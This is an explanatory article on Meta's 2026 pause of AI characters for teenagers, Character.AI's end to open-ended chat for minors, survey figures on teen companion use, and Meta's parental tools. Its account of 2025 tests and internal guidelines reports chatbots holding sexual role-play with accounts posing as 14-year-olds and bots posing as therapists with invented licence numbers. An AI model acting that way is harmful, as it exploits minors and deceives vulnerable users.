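# Meta's 2026 pause of AI characters for teenagers and other companies' limits on minors' use of companion chatbots

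## Companion chatbots, and what it means to pause, ban or redesign them for minors

A companion chatbot is an AI chatbot that a company designs, or a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship such as friendship or romance. Teenagers adopted these chatbots quickly, and from 2025 their operators began to limit what minors (people under 18) could do with them. In January 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp, said it would suspend access to its AI characters for teenagers (users aged 13 to 17). Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, had ended open-ended conversation for minors two months earlier. OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and worked on changing how it behaves for them.

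The companies acted under pressure from parents, regulators and the courts. Magid (2025), in *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, describes two of the lawsuits. The family of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide alleges that a Character.AI chatbot encouraged self-harm, and the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. Magid heads ConnectSafely, a non-profit that has received money from Meta, Character.AI and OpenAI. Character.AI offers personalities to talk to. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for questions and tasks, but teenagers can easily use such a tool as a companion, which is much of the reason limits are hard to set.

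### How an AI character works

An AI character, or persona chatbot, is a chatbot that talks in the role of a character with a name, a personality and often a backstory. Its replies come from a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to plausibly continue whatever text it receives. The persona comes mostly from instructions that the product places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. These may set the character's name, occupation, way of speaking and forbidden subjects. Each time the user sends a message, the product gives the model the instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and the model generates a reply that fits all of them.

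The model itself retains nothing between chats, so many products save notes or summaries of earlier chats and add them to the text the model receives. A character can then bring up a sister's name or last week's exam. This memory is a separate component that can be switched off. According to Magid, OpenAI's parental controls let parents do so in ChatGPT.

Ordinary users write many of the personas. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes Meta's characters as chatbots with different personalities that users create with the company's tools. *Character.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that anyone using Character.AI can make a character, give it an avatar and a voice, and open it to the public. Some imitate famous people or fictional characters. The catalogue is hard to vet because users keep adding to it, which helps explain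 why both companies first tried offering teenagers a smaller selection and later blocked them from chatting with the characters altogether.

A general assistant, such as Meta AI, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a chatbot for answering questions and helping with tasks. It runs on the same kind of model as a companion chatbot, also with instructions and often with memory, but its instructions give it the role of a helper rather than a friend or fictional person.

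Suppose a 15-year-old types, "I didn't get into the school band." A general assistant might reply that this must be disappointing, mention that many bands hold new auditions in spring, and offer to draw up a practice plan. Now suppose the same message goes to Juno, an imaginary character whose instructions describe a cheerful touring drummer who calls the user "bandmate". Juno might reply, "Oh no, bandmate! After all those scales on Sunday? I blew my first audition too. Tell me everything." The same language model could have produced both replies. Juno's mentions Sunday because the software saved a note from an earlier chat, and the failed audition is made up. Juno also invites the teenager to keep talking instead of offering to help with the problem. Nothing in the exchange is harmful, and a disappointed 15-year-old may well prefer Juno's reply.

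Both products allow open-ended chat, meaning conversation with no fixed script, goal or end, so the distinction between them isn't always clear. A teenager can ask a general assistant for comfort about the band audition every evening, instead of a practice plan, and get it. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was frightened of failing a chemistry test and kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" One young respondent in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) wrote: "ChatGPT is my friend." By the definition above, ChatGPT is a companion chatbot for that child. If a company removes every character but keeps its assistant, teenagers may still have this kind of relationship with the assistant.

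### How many teenagers use them

News reports on the subject tend to quote one survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), conducted for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology and media for families. Of the 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 surveyed, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one daily. The questionnaire described companions as "digital friends or characters" and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. It also counted ChatGPT or Claude if the teenager used them as companions, but excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that just answer questions.

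The 72% figure counts teenagers who had used a companion, whether or not they were attached to it. Of the teenagers surveyed, 33% used companions for social interaction or relationships, with some overlap between uses: 18% to practise conversation, 12% for emotional or mental health support, 12% for role-play, 9% as a friend and 8% for romantic or flirtatious exchanges. Nearly half (46%) regarded companions as tools or programs. Among those who had used a companion, 80% spent more time with friends than with the chatbot, though 33% had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person.

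There are reasons to treat the headline figure with care. Robb told Education Week (2025) that some teenagers may have confused companions with ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, which would inflate the number somewhat, but that "a lot of kids" were probably still using companions. The survey ran from 30 April to 14 May 2025 and combined 719 respondents from a panel that the pollster NORC recruits by random sampling with 341 from a panel recruited without it, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). Common Sense Media also has a position to defend, since it was backing legislation to ban these products for minors, according to the release that accompanied the survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025).

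A second survey from the same year suggests that the results depend heavily on how questions are worded. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers of the same ages, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. In that survey, 64% used chatbots of any kind, a smaller share than Robb and Mann had found for companions alone some five months earlier. Both figures are unlikely to be right unless the two groups of teenagers understood the questions differently. The surveys agree much more closely on narrower questions. Pew found that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, and the latter figure matches Robb and Mann's for emotional support. About one American teenager in eight is therefore a fairly solid estimate for that use in 2025, and more reliable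 than any count of "companion users".

The surveys from 2026 cover more people but mix the categories further. Common Sense Media's AI study covered AI of every kind, and its examples included general assistants but no companion apps. The group's later media census, summarised in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), counted chatbots and companions together. NPR reported on a survey of students by the JED Foundation, a mental health group. In November, Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reported the newest figures, which come from Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital.

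| Survey | Sample | Date | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI study, Common Sense Media | 1,204 Americans aged 9–17 | 18–26 March 2026 (fieldwork) | Discussing feelings or personal problems with any AI | 37% of those who use AI |
| Media census, Youth AI Safety Institute | 1,211 Americans aged 9–17 | 27 October 2026 (release) | Free-time use of AI chatbots, companions included | 77% of teenagers ever, 47% at least weekly |
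| JED Foundation, in NPR | 5,500 US students aged 9–17 | 30 October 2026 (report) | Use for schoolwork and also as a companion or in distress | Nearly two-thirds |
| Gallup, in Gault | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | 18 November 2026 (report) | Use of AI as a companion | 33% |

These figures cannot establish whether companion use has risen since 2025, when it was 72%. Gallup's figure comes closest to measuring companion use, but its respondents include adults up to age 22, and most of the countries it covers are not comparable with a US-only sample. The JED figure counts children who ask a chatbot to help them calm down before a test together with those who talk to one as a friend.

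In the AI study, 40% of respondents named ChatGPT as the AI they used most often, and only 2% named an AI from a social media company, such as Meta's. The question was not about companionship, so the answers do not show where teenagers go to talk. Still, given these figures, limits on AI characters alone probably miss a large part of the personal conversations that worry parents. The same study also gives reason not to read too much into those conversations. Given the choice, 56% of the children would take their feelings or personal problems to a trusted adult first, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot.

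### Pause, ban and redesign

News reports often call any restriction a ban. The differences between a pause, a ban and a redesign matter to a teenager who has lost access to a chatbot, and to anyone judging whether a company has kept its word.

In a pause, the company withdraws access and names a condition for restoring it. Meta's suspension of AI characters is a pause. Mosseri and Wang wrote in a January 2026 update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that teenagers would lose access "until the updated experience is ready". Meta set no date and decides for itself when the new version is ready, so a 17-year-old could turn 18 before access returns, and for that user the pause would have the same effect as a ban.

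A ban withdraws a product or function from minors, with no stated way to regain it before they turn 18. Character.AI's decision meets that definition, although minors may still open the app. eSafety notes that since 25 November 2025 they can no longer hold open-ended chats with characters but can make videos, stories and streams with them. The company could fairly say that it redesigned its app for teenagers, but it also banned them from the function that most people came for.

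A redesign changes how a product behaves for minors but still lets them use it for the same thing. Meta's assistant stayed open to teenagers during the pause, and the company says the limits on its answers are based on film ratings for ages 13 and over. Character.AI tried a redesign before its ban. In October 2025, according to Magid, its teenage users had a separate language model with stricter filters, and fewer characters to choose from. Parental supervision tools, which let a parent see or limit a teenager's use through linked accounts, also count as a redesign as long as the chat stays open until a parent acts.

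The terms "pause", "ban" and "redesign" apply to individual products and functions, so all three can describe one company's measures. Meta paused its characters and redesigned its assistant. Even before the pause, it limited teenagers to a group of characters on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies and did not promise to ever give them access to the romantic ones, which amounted to a ban on part of the catalogue. All of these measures depend on age assurance, meaning any method of finding out whether a user is a minor.

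### Chronology, mid-2025 to December 2026

Selected company moves, most of them Meta's:

- Late August to early September 2025: Meta says its chatbots will avoid simulating sexual attraction with minors, and OpenAI promises parental controls, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.
- 14 October 2025: Meta announces PG-13 limits for teenagers' Instagram accounts and says they will cover AI chats, as Ortutay (2025), in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, reported.
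- 17 October 2025: Mosseri and Wang announce that parents will be able to switch off one-on-one chats with Meta's AI characters.
- 23 October 2025: Magid reports that OpenAI is developing a system to detect whether a ChatGPT user is under 18.
- 25 November 2025: Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors takes effect.
- 23 January 2026: Meta announces that it will pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks.
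- 26 August 2026: Meta (2026) announces an agreement with 52 US attorneys general on time limits and stronger detection of teenagers' accounts; the announcement does not mention AI characters.
- 5 October 2026: Parents gain a view of the topics, but not the conversations, in their teenagers' use of the Meta AI app, reports Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.
- 28 October 2026: Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches two new AI apps, including one aimed at kids*, reports the launch of Waddle World, a virtual-pet app for children.
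- 9 November 2026: Meta is extending its age detection worldwide and moving users it judges to be 13 to 17 into teen accounts, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta AI age detection feature is going global* (2026).

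## Meta's pause of AI characters for teenagers

Meta announced the pause on Friday 23 January 2026 by adding four paragraphs to the top of a blog post from October 2025. In the original post, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had promised parents new controls over the AI characters their teenagers talked to. Meta withdrew the characters from teenagers before it had delivered those controls. *Meta abruptly halts teen access to its AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) described the disclosure as quiet and noted that adults would keep the characters.

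### What the pause covers

The pause applies worldwide to "existing AI characters" in all of Meta's apps. Some characters play a role such as a chef or a coach, and others imitate celebrities such as Snoop Dogg and Paris Hilton, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Users make many of the characters with AI Studio, Meta's platform for creating and finding chatbots. Meta made others itself, as state attorneys general noted in a May 2025 letter (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025).

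The pause applies to anyone who has given Meta a teenager's birth date and to people who claim to be adults but whom Meta suspects of being teenagers, based on its age prediction software. Without the second group, a teenager could avoid the pause by entering a false birth date. However, adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers also lose access to the characters.

Meta said only that the pause would start "in the coming weeks". It later wrote on a help page for parents that, to carry out the pause, it had removed the entry points to AI Studio for users under 18 and their option to start new chats with AIs there. It also wrote that teenagers can chat only with Meta AI, not with AI characters.

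Meta AI remained available to teenagers during the pause, and its replies may be more guarded than the characters' were. Meta trains the assistant to refuse romantic or sexual conversations with teenagers and to point them to sources of help when they raise subjects such as suicide or eating disorders.

Meta plans to restore teenagers' access with a new version of the characters. According to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026), the company told the technology site TechCrunch that the new characters would give age-appropriate responses and keep to topics such as education, sport and hobbies. Meta had already described the characters open to teenagers before the pause in almost the same terms, and the one clear difference is that it promised parental controls for the new ones.

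### Meta's reason for pausing

Meta spokesperson Sophie Vogel told The Verge, in an article reprinted in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters*, that after October the company had started on a new generation of characters for both adults and teenagers. "Rather than building the parental controls twice", Meta would pause teenagers' access and build the controls only for the new characters. Meta also told TechCrunch that parents had asked for more insight and control.

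This makes sense as engineering, but it is less clear why Meta cut off teenagers' access to the old characters in the meantime, since they had already been using them without the new controls. The most likely reason is that Meta had told parents to expect the controls early in 2026. If it had left the characters open to teenagers, it would have had to either build controls for a product it was about to replace or visibly miss its deadline.

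The timing of the pause suggests that Meta may have had other motives as well. The announcement came days before a trial was due to start in New Mexico, where the state accused Meta of exposing children to sexual exploitation, and a week before another in Los Angeles over harm that apps do to children, according to The Republic's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters*. The Federal Trade Commission and the Texas attorney general had opened investigations. Meta's lawyers had also tried to keep testimony about the chatbots out of the New Mexico trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026), which cites Wired. Meta therefore had good reason to want to be able to tell a court that teenagers no longer used the product. This does not prove that the trials caused the pause, and Vogel's account may be true but incomplete. But Meta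 had already changed its chatbots for minors several times, and those changes had followed bad publicity.

### The tests and guidelines of 2025

The first of those changes came in April 2025, when the Wall Street Journal published the results of its test conversations with Meta's chatbots. Ukrainska Pravda's *Meta allowed chatbots to have intimate conversations with minors* reports that both the official Meta AI assistant and user-made characters moved easily to intimate subjects, even with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In one test, a chatbot with the licensed voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena took part in a graphic sexual scenario with a user who identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. Fortune (2025) adds that staff in several departments had reportedly raised concerns, and that the actors' contracts restricted this use of their voices.

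A Meta spokesman called the use the Journal described "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The criticism has some merit, because reporters' tests can show that a chatbot will have such a conversation but not how often real teenagers have one. But a 14-year-old could plausibly steer a chatbot towards sex, and a safeguard for minors has to work for that child too. The tests also found the same problem in Meta's AI assistant, which Meta kept available to teenagers when it later paused the characters.

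Meta nevertheless said it had taken additional measures. Within days, 404 Media reporters tried to open AI Studio from several accounts with birth dates that put the user under 18 and got an error message each time, while their adult accounts still worked (*Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio*). That morning, 404 Media had published a separate investigation of AI Studio chatbots that posed as therapists and invented licence numbers. Meta did not immediately answer questions about the block. By October it was saying that teenagers had access to a limited group of characters, so the January pause was probably not the first time minors had been unable to use some of Meta's characters.

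In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that set rules for the company's assistant and for the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. They also allowed false medical information and racist arguments. Computing's *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed passages after Reuters raised concerns.

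The guidelines were harder to dismiss than the tests because they were Meta's own rules, not replies a reporter had coaxed from a chatbot, and they classed such conversations as acceptable. Meta called the language "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and one of its representatives described the passages as hypothetical examples. It is unclear from either explanation how the passages got into the rules or how long they stayed there. The rules also do not show how often chatbots held such conversations.

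Later that month Meta said it was retraining its characters so that they would not discuss self-harm, suicide or disordered eating with teenagers. The plan of October 2025 went further and gave parents a part to play. Mosseri and Wang promised that a parent would be able to:

- switch off a teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters altogether;
- block particular characters and leave the rest;
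- see the topics a teenager discussed with the characters and with Meta AI.

Parents could already see whether a teenager was chatting with characters and limit total time in an app to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta planned to introduce the new controls on Instagram in early 2026, in English, in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The controls would not let parents switch off the assistant.

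Under this plan, teenagers would have kept access to the characters unless a parent objected. The pause removed that access, and parents could no longer allow it, even if, for example, a mother thought a football-coach character was good for her son.

### The messages made public in New Mexico

On 26 January, three days after the announcement, internal Meta emails and messages became public in the New Mexico case. Meta had to hand them over to the state's attorney general, Raul Torrez, during legal discovery. Torrez alleges that Meta, "driven by" its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's advice and failed to protect children from sexually exploitative conversations with its chatbots. The fullest account is a Reuters report, reprinted by DZRH News as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

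Most of the dated messages come from the first three months of 2024, around the time Meta released the chatbots. Some concern adults rather than teenagers. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in January that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters presented as under 18. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block these characters because such a product "sexualizes minors".

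In other messages, from February, an employee whose name is blacked out relayed Mark Zuckerberg's view that the chatbots should not hold sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not have under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a 20 February meeting, he asked for rules "less restrictive than proposed", a public case based on choice and "non-censorship", and freedom for adults to have "racier" conversations about sex. In March one employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by "Mark". The two also mentioned work on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

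Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that the state cites. The February message and the meeting summary are other people's accounts of his views. The March message is even less direct because its writer reports what managers said he had decided, and managers sometimes use a chief executive's name to end an argument. The messages are more credible because their writers were describing decisions to colleagues as they happened, and their accounts broadly agree. They are also consistent with what unnamed insiders told the Wall Street Journal in 2025, that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits to make the chatbots more engaging.

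Together, the messages are decent evidence that staff believed Zuckerberg wanted looser rules than they had proposed and had ruled out an off switch for parents. They do not show that he approved explicit conversations with young teenagers, and the February message suggests he did not. But that message does not mention older teenagers, so an employee who read it could reasonably have wondered what rule applied to a 16-year-old.

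Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He said that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create under-18 characters for romance. The February message supports him on both points. In the remarks Reuters quoted, Stone did not dispute the message about parental controls. Judging whether the selection is misleading would require the documents that the state left out. Meta also complains of selective quotation in its general response to lawsuits over young users.

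In another email, Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the company's AI companions. "Is that really what we want these products to be known for", he asked. Clegg gave no usage figures, but at least one senior executive evidently did not regard such use as hypothetical, which seems inconsistent with Meta's response to the Journal's tests.

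In January 2026 Meta withdrew the characters until it could offer parental controls. According to its employees' messages, its chief executive had rejected controls of this kind two years earlier. Meta presented the pause as proof of its commitment to "delivering on our promise of parental controls for AI" in a statement to Engadget, quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. If the March 2024 message is accurate, Meta could have begun building those controls around the time the chatbots came out.

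### What parents got during 2026

With teenagers unable to use the characters, Meta's new parental tools covered its assistant, Meta AI. In April the company introduced the topic insights it had promised in October, first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and Brazil. A parent who supervises a teenager's account on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram can open a tab to see the topics the teenager has asked Meta AI about in that app over the past seven days. A topic appears even when the assistant declined to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).

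Meta deliberately limits the detail in the insights. Parents see up to ten broad topics, such as School, Travel or Health and Well-being, but no messages or replies. Teenagers can see the same list. Each topic has a fixed set of sub-topics, and Meta displays all of them regardless of which ones the teenager raised. In Meta's example, a teenager asks how to comfort a friend whose siblings ignore him, and the parent sees "Relationships". That topic also covers couples, families, self-identity and "interactions with AI", so the parent would see the same heading if the teenager had spent the week telling the chatbot how much it meant to them.

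Meta may also be unable to categorise messages that are too short or lack context, such as "hey, whatsup?", in which case it shows no topic. People who chat for company often write in fragments, while homework questions tend to be long and specific. The tool may therefore work worst for companionship, the use that worries parents most, although Meta has published no figures that would show whether it does.

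Meta says the list is meant to start conversations and was never meant for surveillance. With the list, the company offers parents questions it developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center, which studies online abuse among teenagers. Parents can ask, for example, whether their child has ever taken something to an AI because that "felt easier than asking a real person". This is a sensible question about companionship, and parents could ask it without the insights tab.

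In July Meta added alerts for the most serious conversations. They extend a measure from February, when Instagram began alerting supervising parents to repeated searches for terms associated with suicide or self-harm (Ortutay, 2026). For the new alerts, a dedicated AI system flags chats with Meta AI in which a teenager seems to refer to hurting themselves, even indirectly, and a person at Meta reviews every flagged chat. If the reviewer decides an alert is warranted, Meta sends one to the supervising parent with expert advice on how to talk about the subject. Meta (2026) says it will send the alert even when the teenager's intention is unclear, and accept some false alarms.

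Human review spares some parents a frightening false alarm, but reviewers never see the conversations that the software fails to flag. Review also takes time, and Meta gives no target in its announcement for how quickly parents will be alerted. Meta ties the review to the period in which it is still improving detection and doesn't describe it as permanent. ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026) reported that the alerts began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and that Meta promised them to supervising parents everywhere by the end of 2026.

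The alerts reduce teenagers' privacy. A teenager who knows that a stranger may review a chat and alert their parents may decide to confide in no one, or in a chatbot that sends no alerts. Larry Magid of ConnectSafely, a non-profit that has received money from Meta, said in Meta's announcement that he had advocated for the alerts. He argued that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know if their child may be in danger. His argument is strongest when the danger is real and the parent can help. However, a parent can also be the source of the distress, and the announcement does not explain what a reviewer should do in that case.

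The July announcement included two other changes to the assistant. More than 75 clinicians who specialise in teenagers' mental health had reviewed its answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. Meta was using their comments to make the assistant acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly. Meta also extended Limited Content, a stricter setting that parents can choose on Instagram, to Meta AI, which declines a wider range of prompts when the setting is on. The company said it was also building a way to contact emergency services when a user of any age appeared to be at imminent risk. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025.

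Until October, the insights covered Meta AI inside the social apps but not in the separate Meta AI app, so a teenager could keep topics off the list by using that app instead. On 5 October, Meta began extending supervision to it. Parents can now see a week's topics from the Meta AI app and apply the Limited Content setting there, Hutchinson reported. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes the tools as global.

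### Whose job it is to protect teenagers

Fairplay, an American non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, objected on the day the topic insights appeared. Its executive director, Josh Golin, said in Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask Meta* (2026) that Meta was "once again putting the burden on parents" instead of building a safe product from the start. In his view, the chatbots exist mainly to keep young people on the platform by encouraging unhealthy emotional attachment, which a list of topics does not address, and Meta should end chatbots for minors.

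Golin also gave a reason to doubt that the tools would work. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a 2025 report that Fairplay co-wrote, found that nearly two-thirds of the safety tools Meta had advertised for teenagers on Instagram either did not work or did not exist. This is a serious finding about Meta's record, but Fairplay is a campaign group rather than a neutral tester, and the report came out before Meta launched the AI insights and alerts. In July, Fairplay staff attorney Brendan Bouffard called the alerts "a step in the right direction" in *Statement on Meta AI Teen Self-Harm Alerts to Supervising Parents* (2026), but added that there was little reason to trust that they would work as advertised.

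Meta argues that parents add a layer of protection on top of the limits on what Meta AI will discuss, which apply to every teenage account even if no parent has set anything up. Supervision gives parents information that only they can use well, because a parent can tell whether three questions about sleep reflect an exam week or a more serious problem. The company also argues that AI helps teenagers, for instance with difficult subjects or learning to code, and that closing the assistant would deprive all of them of this help. It can point to growing use of its tools, since the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in a year.

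A doubling means little without the starting figure, which Meta did not give in its announcement. Every tool from 2026 that involves parents depends on enrolment. There are no insights or alerts for a teenager whose parents have never opened the supervision settings, and families with the least time or the worst relationships are presumably the least likely to enrol. For those teenagers, Fairplay's objection is hard to answer. It is weaker against the defaults, which require no action from parents, and weakest against the pause, which protects teenagers equally however attentive their parents are. By withdrawing the characters, Meta did for one product roughly what Golin wanted it to do for all its chatbots.

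The disagreement is therefore about what the assistant is mainly for. If Golin is right that its main purpose is to create attachment, supervising it is a poor substitute for removing it. In his statement, he gives no evidence for this claim about Meta AI in particular. If the assistant is mostly a homework helper that some teenagers lean on, supervision and default limits look more proportionate. Meta holds the usage data that would help to decide which description is more accurate.

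### Whether it is still a pause

The last dated report on the characters is from 23 April 2026, when The American Bazaar reported that teenagers' access was paused and that the plans for blocking controls had shifted. Meta's help page, which is undated but describes the insights launched that month, also limits teenagers to Meta AI. The July announcement was about the assistant and did not mention characters, and the October tools were for the Meta AI app. None of these sources shows that new characters for teenagers had appeared by early December 2026. A return by then is unlikely, because Meta had said the new characters would come with parental controls and would have had good reason to advertise them, yet they were absent from both the July and October news.

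Meta has given no date for restoring access, but the pause is not a ban as long as Meta stands by its condition for ending it. That condition is weak because Meta has published no standard that the new characters must meet, such as a rate of unsafe replies in testing or approval by its own expert council, so an outsider can't tell whether the work is nearly finished or has stopped. Meta's descriptions of the new version also differ slightly. Vogel described a new generation of characters for everyone, while Meta told TechCrunch about a special version for teenagers. Vogel's phrase "when that new iteration is available for teens" leaves Meta free to release the new characters to adults while still withholding them from teenagers.

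Meta also has less reason to hurry than it did in January. Teenagers can still use its AI assistant. Meta has lost in New Mexico and agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle with the states, and bringing back the characters would draw attention to the 2025 scandals again. A long delay may therefore suit the company, though it has not said so.

The pause has already worked as a ban for the oldest teenagers, because anyone older than about 17 years and two months when Meta announced it had turned 18 by the end of November. "Open-ended pause" would be the fairest description of the measure. The word "pause" will no longer fit if Meta releases its new characters to adults and names no condition for teenagers, or if it drops the teenage version.

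## Bans: Character.AI's end to open-ended chat, and services for adults only

Character.AI went further than Meta and named no condition under which minors would regain open-ended chat. On 29 October 2025, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Several families had already sued the company over harm to their children.

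### From a two-hour cap to no chat

Character.AI phased the chats out in just under four weeks. At first minors could chat for two hours a day, and the company said it would reduce the allowance over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Until it had fuller age checks, the company judged users' ages by the type of character they chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

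From 25 November, Character.AI allowed minors no open-ended chat. They could still keep their accounts, generate images within safety limits, make videos and streams with characters, and reread their old chats. Keeping those chats available meant that the company still held them when it went bankrupt a year later.

The main replacement for conversation was Stories, a format for interactive fiction. A user picks two or three characters and a genre, then writes a premise or has the software generate one. The software tells a branching story in illustrated scenes, pausing for the user to choose what happens next. A 15-year-old could put a drummer character into a story about a touring band and decide whether the band plays on or goes home, but the format is not meant for telling the drummer about a real audition the teenager failed and getting sympathy in reply.

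### Why the company gave up on filters

Before the ban, Character.AI spent a year trying to make the chats safer. In October 2024, on the day a bereaved family filed a wrongful-death suit, it introduced changes meant to stop its chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. These changes and the separate teenage version of the service controlled which characters teenagers could talk to and what the characters could say, but teenagers could still talk to a character every night about anything the filters allowed.

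In explaining the ban, Character.AI said that news reports and regulators had raised questions about the content teenagers might encounter and about how open-ended chat in general might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). A better filter is a reasonable response to the worry that a chatbot might say something sexual or encourage self-harm. But it does little to stop a teenager from coming to depend on a character that is always available and always agreeable, because each message may be harmless on its own. If that dependence is the concern, the company had to end open-ended chat for teenagers altogether.

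*After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* quotes Karandeep Anand, then Character.AI's chief executive, telling the New York Times that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment". Elsewhere he denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the decision. He said it was the right course while the long-term effects of chatbots on teenagers were unknown, and noted that OpenAI had acknowledged that long conversations can become unpredictable.

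Character.AI was arguing from caution. It offered no evidence that well-filtered chat had harmed anyone, and such evidence could have been used against it in the lawsuits it faced. Those lawsuits also gave it a more immediate reason to act, as did questions from regulators and a bill on the subject that two US senators had announced the day before. But the argument doesn't depend on the company's motives, and it poses a problem for other companies. Teenagers can also have open-ended conversations with ChatGPT or Meta AI, and if good filters are not enough on Character.AI, it is hard to see why they would be enough there. The most likely answer is that teenagers use general assistants less for company, but that would need its own evidence.

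The first reactions were mostly favourable. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for families suing the company, called the ban a step in the right direction and hoped that others would follow, though he said chatbot developers still had to take responsibility for what they had already done. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared it to film and video-game companies rating their own products by age, and approved of it partly because a private company had chosen it freely. Both spoke to Bloomberg Government for its article *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. A year later, state attorneys general objected to the ban because it was voluntary.

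### Whether "ban" is the right word

After Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, they could still open the app and use its other features. SiliconANGLE wrote incorrectly that the company was barring them from the app. The Kentucky Attorney General's Office, which sued the company in January 2026, wrote in its complaint that the change was "not a complete ban".

That is true of the service as a whole, but "ban" is the right word for what happened to open-ended chat. Offering a substitute makes a measure a redesign only if people can keep doing the same thing in a different way, and Stories does not let teenagers confide in a character. Teenagers who used the app to invent plots with fictional heroes lost fairly little, but those who used it for company lost nearly everything. Unlike Meta, Character.AI had no general assistant for them to fall back on.

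Stories is the strongest reason to hesitate to call the restriction a ban. In October 2026 the attorneys general complained that the restriction did not cover it. How much this matters depends on how freely minors can write in a story and characters can answer. The restriction is still a ban if users can only choose among fixed branches. But if they can steer each scene by typing whatever they like, a patient teenager could recreate something close to a chat, and the restriction would start to look like a redesign.

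The ban may also not be permanent. Anand said that the company would not reverse it even if users were angry, but by October 2026 Character.AI had another chief executive, Colin Adams, and was looking for a buyer.

### How many minors it affected

Press reports said the ban would affect about 10% of users. The figure comes from Anand, who said that less than 10% of the service's roughly 20 million monthly users reported being under 18, or at most two million people. SiliconANGLE expected all of them to leave the app, but Anand's figure only shows how many would lose access to open-ended chat.

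The attorneys general cite a second count, which Kentucky's complaint took from the company's own records. By 13 March 2025, people had created more than 21.6 million accounts in the United States, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a small news site's close reading of the states' court notice. The share is again just under 10%, but Anand counted monthly active users, while the states counted every American account, including those opened once and forgotten.

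Both figures rely on the birth dates users entered, so both are probably too low. A 14-year-old who wanted the less filtered version had an obvious reason to claim to be 18. A Pew Research Center survey from autumn 2025 also suggests a higher number. It found that 9% of American teenagers used Character.AI. That would be nearly two million people in the United States alone, about as many minors as the company counted in a month across all its users. The comparison is rough because Pew did not ask about monthly use.

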